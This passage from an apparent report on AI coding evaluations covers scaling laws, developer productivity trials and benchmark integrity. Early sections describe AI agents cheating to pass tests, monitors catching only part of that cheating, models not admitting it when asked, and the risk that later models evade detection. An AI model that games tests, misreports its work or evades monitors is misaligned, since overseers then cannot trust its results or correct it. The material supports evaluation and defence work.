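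Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so a few runs can change the estimate substantially. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the resulting estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours is a 24-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, which would take over 16 months at the pace METR reported in November of one doubling every 3.6 months. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 was about one doubling ahead of GPT-5.2. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at 270 hours, but at 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

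The best rule for scoring runs with cheating depends on the purpose of the estimate. Such a run is a failure for someone who wants the work done, but counting it as one may be too harsh when estimating what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly under a stricter prompt.

Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on its other runs of similar length. If models look for answers mainly on the hardest problems, as Gui found, it would have done worse, and 71 hours is too high. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier. But all of their tasks were impossible, so the model may simply have found shortcuts sooner on the easier ones. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

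METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Preventing and detecting false passes

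The simplest precaution is to hide the tests. In ImpossibleBench, this cut cheating to almost nothing, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped some of the cheating. Zeng and colleagues compromise in Multi-step SWE by often giving agents public checks to run as they work, but grading them mostly on different cases. The grader also rebuilds the program from the agent's source code instead of relying on anything the agent has already compiled.

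Designers can also attack their own benchmark before they release it. The SWE-Marathon team told an agent to cheat on each proposed task, then repaired or rejected the tasks where it succeeded. Many benchmarks need this kind of check. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent built to exploit weaknesses in grading, which got full marks on six of eight well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. This result doesn't mean that the published scores on those benchmarks came from cheating.

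A check for loopholes can go out of date. Anthropic tested its computer-use environments before training, but partly with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes. It has since found that weaker models discover more loopholes when given much more computing time.

Evaluators also check for cheating after a run, usually by having a language model read the record. Zhong and colleagues could measure how well this works because every pass on their tasks was a known cheat. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it had followed a faulty test to keep the program compatible with older versions. If a monitor catches 60% of cheating, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of runs, the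 true rate of cheating is about 17%.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models and that all of them attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

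Some false passes go undetected because an agent can gradually fit its program to the tests it can see without taking any single step that looks like cheating. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. A fall in detected cheating is also hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR warns that if later models seem much better behaved, they may have learned to avoid detection, and outside testers could not rule that out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

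## How results change with model size, samples and training

Developers can raise a coding score by using more computing power (compute) for a larger model, more training, more samples per problem or more working time. The score, averaged over many problems, tends to follow a smooth curve as each of these increases. Each further gain of the same size usually requires multiplying the compute, and near the maximum score even that produces smaller and smaller gains. Most of the curves come from only a few models, and those for training are less reliable for code than for mathematics.

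### Larger models

Austin and colleagues tested models of one design, with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, on MBPP. The share of problems solved by at least one of 80 samples rose in nearly a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of model size. This is log-linear scaling, in which the score rises by about the same amount each time the size grows by the same factor. For a model with N parameters,

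score = a + b log N

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The team gives exact figures for three of the models on a subset of 100 problems:

| Parameters | Problems solved by any sample | Samples that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

A line through the first and last scores rises by about 23 points for each tenfold increase in size. It puts the middle model at 56%, 8 points above its actual score, but 100 problems are too few for a precise check. The share of correct samples rose less regularly, by a factor of 1.8 while the size grew more than eightfold and then by a factor of 2.6 while the size doubled. The full test set showed the same contrast. Someone who accepts a single suggestion depends on the share of correct samples, which is the less predictable measure.

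The line showed no sign of flattening up to 137 billion parameters, but it cannot continue indefinitely because scores are capped at 100%. On the subset of 100 problems, it would reach 100% at about 6 trillion parameters. It would also fall below zero for models with fewer than about 230 million parameters, so it can only describe the middle of the true curve, which must bend at both ends.

Other changes can improve results as much as using a larger model. Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their models (trained them a little further) on just 374 problems. This added about ten points at most sizes, roughly what the line gives for a threefold increase in parameters. Putting two worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised the largest model's score from 43.2% to 59.0%, which corresponds to a fivefold increase in parameters.

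Model size predicts scores even less reliably when models differ in their training. In Ginsburg's experiments on the IOI 2025 problems, with one sample per problem, a 30-billion-parameter model with contest training earned 48.5% of the points, while a 550-billion-parameter model without it earned 45.5%.

### Predicting GPT-4's score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real forecast made from such a curve. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company registered predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval problems. It based them on smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The formula was

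−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always passes, and it grows as pass rates fall.

Suppose a model has a 10% pass rate on every problem in a group, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of that rate. Three such increases raise the pass rate to 32%, 56% and then 75%. The pass rate keeps approaching 100% but never exceeds it, whereas a straight line would eventually go above 100%.

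OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because pass rates close to zero are very difficult to measure in small models. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This was a strong test because the company could not adjust the predictions afterwards. But the company predicted an average of logarithms, which depends more heavily on the harder problems in each group than an ordinary score does. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. The prediction was therefore not a forecast of the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on the whole benchmark. It also required a series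 of smaller models trained in the same way, which outsiders usually don't have.

### Predicting how well a model predicts code

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, is easier to forecast than a pass rate. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Code*, 2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on public code. They fitted formulas for predicting loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, then checked them on three runs with a larger compute budget.

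With about the same training compute, a 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on 341 billion tokens had a lower loss than a 6.4-billion-parameter model trained on 127 billion. The best ratio was about 150 tokens per parameter, while the usual ratio for ordinary text is 20. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is so repetitive that a model needs a lot of it to see anything new. Adding ordinary text helped when code was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful.

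The better of their two formulas predicted the loss of the best large run to within about 0.1%. Over the original 117 runs, the two formulas had average errors of 0.82% and 1.03%. One implies that the loss can never fall below about 0.22, while the other has no lower limit, so a close fit does not show whether progress will eventually stop.

A model with a low loss can still write programs that fail, because one wrong symbol can break a thousand-token program while hardly changing the average loss.

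### More samples from the same model

Giving a model more attempts at each problem can also improve results without changing the model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured pass@k, which they call coverage. On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, coverage for the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

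They found that coverage c after k samples often follows

c ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. The two SWE-bench Lite scores give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. With these values, the formula predicts 27% for five attempts, and the measured score was 29.6%.

Coverage grows slowly because problems differ so much in difficulty. A model will almost certainly solve a problem within 50 attempts if its chance on each attempt is 10%, but it will probably still have failed after 1,000 if the chance is 0.01%. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples, so repeated sampling is not enough for a model that almost never writes a correct program. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training contained too little code.

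Repeated attempts with a weak model can cost less than one attempt with a strong one. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold cost $51 and solved 26.7% of the issues.

However, the comparison is biased towards the DeepSeek model, which had five attempts to Claude's one and relied on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the correct ones. A developer with a new issue usually has no such tests and would have to read five patches to find a good one. The same objection applies to comparing 56% from 250 attempts with 43%, the best single-attempt score at the time.

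Without an answer key, picking out a correct answer can be much harder than generating one. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, which misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, and with a model that scores answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved.

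In 2021, Codex also lost most of the benefit of generating 100 samples when there were no tests to choose among them. Better scoring models recover some of that benefit. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that using an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.7-billion-parameter one to pick the best of eight programs raised the average result from 38.2 to 44.2.

Tests are better at selecting correct solutions, but they can still be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when run repeatedly on the same patch. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Part of the gain from thousands of samples can therefore come from luck, because a model gets more chances to match an arbitrary requirement.

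### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

AlphaCode relied on selection rules that people had designed. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares that approach with training a model to check its own work. The company's o1 and o3 models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the chains that lead to correct results. OpenAI also built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on code and a hand-built strategy for contests. It estimated their ratings in simulated Codeforces contests:

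| System | Main change | Rating | Percentile of human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No training in long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | Further training | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | More reinforcement learning on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
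| o1-ioi with the full strategy | Also groups and ranks programs | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | Much more training, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, 285 of them from the simple filter. But training raised o3's rating by more than the whole strategy raised o1-ioi's.

The results on the 2024 IOI problems were similar. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs, grouped them by behaviour as AlphaCode had, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, and scored 213 points out of 600. Random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360, which shows that the selection strategy had missed correct programs among those generated.

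With 50 submissions, o3 scored 396. It had learned some of the checking that engineers had programmed into o1-ioi. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow but simple solution first, then checked its fast solution's outputs against it.

OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-built strategies. The comparison supports this for these systems, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The o3 version that took the IOI test also had newer training data, and OpenAI does not say how much compute each model used. The IOI result also does not measure success on a single attempt, because o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most compute. The improvement carried over to ordinary code repairs, where o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified without any special selection.

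In 2026, Ginsburg's team found that reinforcement learning had a much smaller effect. Training raised their 30-billion-parameter model's score on the IOI 2025 set by 161 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions, added 150 of those points, and reinforcement learning added the other 11.

The two findings are compatible. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the smaller model could copy abilities that it would otherwise have had to discover. A company that already has the strongest model has no stronger model to copy. Ginsburg's reinforcement learning run was also short, and it could learn only from problems on which some of the model's 16 attempts succeeded and others failed.

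Researchers still use hand-built strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used large-scale sampling, grouping and ranking to bring the open model gpt-oss-120b to gold level on the 2025 IOI problems.

The advantage of a larger model can also depend on how many attempts it gets, which a comparison at any one budget would not show. Ginsburg's 550-billion-parameter model, after its own contest training, led the small one by only about 13 points with a single sample per problem, but by 44 points with 200 samples. When both models could submit programs and learn from the scores, the larger one was behind after the first round (344 to 361) and ahead after the fifth (502 to 468).

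### How predictable reinforcement learning is

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to look for a predictable curve. They settled on an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

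The performance ceiling depends on the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods led early in training and fell behind later, so a short comparison can favour the worse method. A larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter one.

Most of this evidence is about mathematics, but Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, and its scores on both followed the predicted curves. However, they tested it on held-out problems from the same collections as the training problems, which is easier than a new benchmark.

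In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. On separate benchmarks, the curves predicted later mathematics results well but coding results less reliably.

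A log-linear formula and an S-shaped one fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear formula, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off. The first 200 steps were therefore not enough to tell which formula would hold, and a long forecast depends heavily on that choice.

Cheng and colleagues also found that training can change what a model gains from repeated sampling. They grouped solutions by strategy and found that training on mathematics reduced the average number of different strategies in up to 16 attempts at a question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search every time.

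Concentrating on a favoured strategy helps when that strategy works, but it can stop the model from solving problems that need a rarer one. In several cases, especially in mathematics, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose while the share solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On CodeContests, coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training had included code. The gains from training and from extra samples therefore cannot simply be added together.

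Smooth curves may not exist for every kind of task. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two computer games and could extrapolate performance to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing the game score with a rating based on comparisons between agents. They argue against assuming that such laws exist in any given environment.

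### More time on one task

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how an agent's work improves during a single long run. Its 134 tasks include 36 in software engineering, along with scientific problems, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents have at least 12 hours per task, and experts took an average of 57. An agent can test its own work and submit versions to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments.

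ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is working time, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. Going from two hours to four gained 6.7 points, and going from four to eight gained 4.1, so each doubling of time brought less.

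The extremely close fit is less surprising because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes the plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. ByteDance Seed also used the first 6.5 hours to predict the rest, with a typical error below one point, but most of the improvement had already happened by then. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

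One experiment tested whether agents benefit from their earlier work or only from having more chances. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best attempts averaged 36.1, so in this setting keeping the work and feedback helped more than starting again.

In one run, an agent reconstructing a gravitational wave signal made 224 submissions, and only 27 noticeably raised its best score. Without the judge, the agent would have had to identify those 27 improvements itself.

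### Why release dates mix all these causes

The smooth relations differ in what they measure and in how many models researchers have tested:

| What increases | What changes smoothly | Models tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | MBPP problems solved by any of 80 samples | One family | Austin and colleagues |
| Training compute | Average log pass rate on most HumanEval problems | GPT-4 and smaller models trained in a similar way | OpenAI |
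| Model size and data | Loss on code | One design, mostly under 4 billion parameters | Luo and colleagues |
| Samples | Coverage | Several families, with exceptions | Brown and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Pass rate on unused problems, mostly in mathematics | Two models | Khatri and colleagues |
| Working time | Best score so far, averaged over many tasks | Five models from four developers | ByteDance Seed |

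Each of these studies changes one or two factors and keeps the rest as constant as possible. A chart of scores by release date does not isolate factors in this way, because a company may change the model's size, training data, reinforcement learning, reasoning time and scaffold between releases, and it seldom publishes the details. Ginsburg cites this as a reason it is hard to tell what produced gold-medal results in programming contests.

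In EdgeBench, ByteDance Seed measured how many points agents gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. The gain was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The similar starting scores make prior knowledge a less likely explanation for the difference, but they don't show whether larger models, better training or longer reasoning produced it.

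The mix of causes matters because some can grow quickly only for a while. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, the initial training on text. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the combined total by about a third. A second tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the compute used for pretraining.

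A developer in that position could keep multiplying this part of the budget at the old rate only by multiplying the whole budget too. Someone could still find new methods that keep scores rising, but the curves for existing methods don't show when that will happen.

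## Randomised trials with working developers

Benchmarks leave out much of the work of using a model. A developer has to explain the task, wait for the code, read it and often repair it, which can take longer than writing the code by hand. A randomised trial measures the tool's net effect on work that people have to finish. Researchers randomly choose who may use the tool, or on which tasks, so the comparison doesn't depend on who likes AI.

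The main trials found effects in opposite directions. In 2022, freelancers with an early autocomplete tool wrote a small program in less than half the time taken by those without it. In 2025, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with much stronger tools than without AI. A follow-up with newer tools suggests they save time, but its estimates are unreliable because some developers no longer want to work without AI.

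### The Copilot trials

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, using OpenAI's Codex model. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 95 freelance programmers, 45 of whom got Copilot. They all had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests, which they could see but not change. They earned more if they finished faster.

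The comparison covers the 35 people in each group who completed the task and a survey. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives a range of 21% to 56% for randomised trials of such tools, so this result is at the top of that range.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) examined how Copilot affected developers' ordinary work. It combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total, and counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. Copilot users completed 26% more. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer,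 and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

The companies offered Copilot at random but could not make people use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who used Copilot because of the offer. Suppose an offer raises a group's average output by 10% and leads 40% of its members to use the tool. If the others are unaffected, the users' own output must have risen by about 25%. This correction also magnifies the noise, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

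Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. That trial showed an estimated 39% drop in pull requests, with a very large margin of error, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. Evidence on code quality was mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

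### METR's slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers. The developers had worked on their repositories for an average of five years, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI.

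In one issue, a function that splits text into sentences treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer fixed it in 24 minutes.

When the draw allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the total time that developers reported spending on an issue, including changes after other people reviewed the code. METR expressed the effect as

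S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Over 246 issues, S was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues in the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrects for this.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

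Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI
- they knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI's output was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects

The team treats this analysis as speculative, since 16 developers are too few to separate the causes. Optimism must have played some part, though, because developers were free to ignore the AI and could have avoided most of the lost time if they had recognised when it was slowing them down.

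### Believed and measured speed

Before they began, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were no better. 34 specialists in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 in machine learning predicted 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

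People can also underestimate the benefit. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, participants put the gain from Copilot at 35% on average, well below the measured figure. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average as the people who had used it. In both trials, people who had used the tool gave similar estimates to people who had not, which suggests that their estimates reflected expectations more than experience.

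METR researcher Nate Rush told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

Surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up have the same weakness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and nobody timed the respondents' work.

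### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. Becker, Rush and colleagues report results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). S was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new recruits. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

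METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

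A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures a cut from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

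METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Extreme cases are easier to judge, since few people would mistake a two-hour job for a 20-hour one.

Other problems make the size of the effect uncertain. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls the trial method "now unreliable". A material speedup is plausible, but the case for it rests more on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias than on the estimates themselves.

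METR (2026) is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would give people who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

### Trials later in 2026

A much larger trial in August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), dealt with some of these problems. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company in India to no AI, Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of weaker and stronger Claude models. Participants learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away because of it. The trial's registry entry lists no results.

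Each participant had two sessions of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks on an internal application whose code had never been online. Hidden tests determined the score. Because the working time was fixed, it doesn't matter how participants divided their attention between tasks. In one session the requirements came from a formal specification, and in the other from an interview with a non-programmer. Comparing the two directly tests whether AI helps less when the developer has to work out what to build.

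The average effect will still need careful interpretation. The team removed tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, which probably makes AI look less useful than it is in ordinary work. They also assumed that employees who don't normally write code would score zero without AI, which could make AI look more useful than it is.

Two smaller trials measured what people understood afterwards. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did worse on questions about their own code. Without the agent, they were hardly better than the chatbot's users at extending it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the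 formation of coding skills* (2026) likewise found lower comprehension among AI users in a trial with 52 developers, except among those who used AI for explanations.

AI can still slow developers down on specialised work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a very small industrial comparison in which developers with an agent finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit on the first day. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes.

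### Why the signs differ

| Trial | Tools | Work | Outcome | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | One small new program | Time to pass visible tests | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Normal work at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more (about 6% to 46% more) |
| METR, first trial | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Own long-standing projects | Time, including changes after review | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
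| METR, second trial, returning developers | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Own projects | Time | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, second trial, new recruits | As above | Own projects, some small or new | Time | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

In these trials, AI tools saved programmers time in 2022 but slowed them down in 2025. Better models cannot explain this change, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far stronger than Codex. The way people used the tools may have contributed, because checking a larger change takes longer than the few seconds needed to judge a suggested line. Better tools more likely explain the improvement between METR's two trials, although the pay and the participants also changed.

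Familiarity with the code is a more plausible explanation. People who know a project well have less time to save, and METR's first group slowed down more on the issues they knew best. In the Copilot trials, less experienced programmers seemed to gain the most. However, the new recruits in METR's second trial had a smaller estimated saving than the returning developers, even though they worked on a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that this difference could be due to chance.

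The trials also differed in what counted as finished. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the program passed tests that the developer could see. METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers on demanding projects. The maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches showed that this is a stricter standard than passing tests.

In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. A study that counted lines might therefore have reported a gain. Pull requests are a better measure, but people can split a job into more of them.

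Productivity gains also vary widely by measure in data from outside randomised trials. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared matched groups among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, and found that a single study typically uses five.

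Differences in familiarity and in the standard for finished work are together the most plausible explanation for the trials' opposite effects. No trial has varied either one while keeping the tool and the outcome measure the same, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

### Speed and coding ability

Time savings depend on the person, the task and the tool as well as the model, so they are a poor measure of how well the model codes. The largest saving in the table came from the weakest model, Codex. It failed most HumanEval problems on the first try, but a programmer could ignore its bad suggestions and keep the good ones.

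A slowdown doesn't show that a model is incapable. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often write the core of a correct solution to issues from several of the repositories used in the trial. It typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. For a developer who could write the core quickly anyway, finding and fixing these problems may have taken more time than the model saved.

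A model could be very good at writing code and still speed up a project only slightly, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes 40% of the time, a model that wrote the code instantly would save 40%, unless it also took over some of the planning, testing or review.

To separate the model's contribution from the person's, a trial must also test the model alone on the same tasks. Bennett and colleagues did this by having the models in their trial attempt every task without human help. If people with AI score no higher than the model alone, their score mostly reflects the model's ability. If they score much higher, they are contributing something the model lacks.

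## Records of real use and reports of large projects

Trials with developers are slow and cover few people. Companies that build coding agents can also draw evidence from records of what their own staff ask the agents to do. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Earlier that year, agents supervised by one engineer had translated a program of half a million lines into another language in eleven days. The translation was a far larger job, but the agents had an existing program to copy and more than a million automatic checks.

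### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. This breakdown combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

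| Kind of work | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
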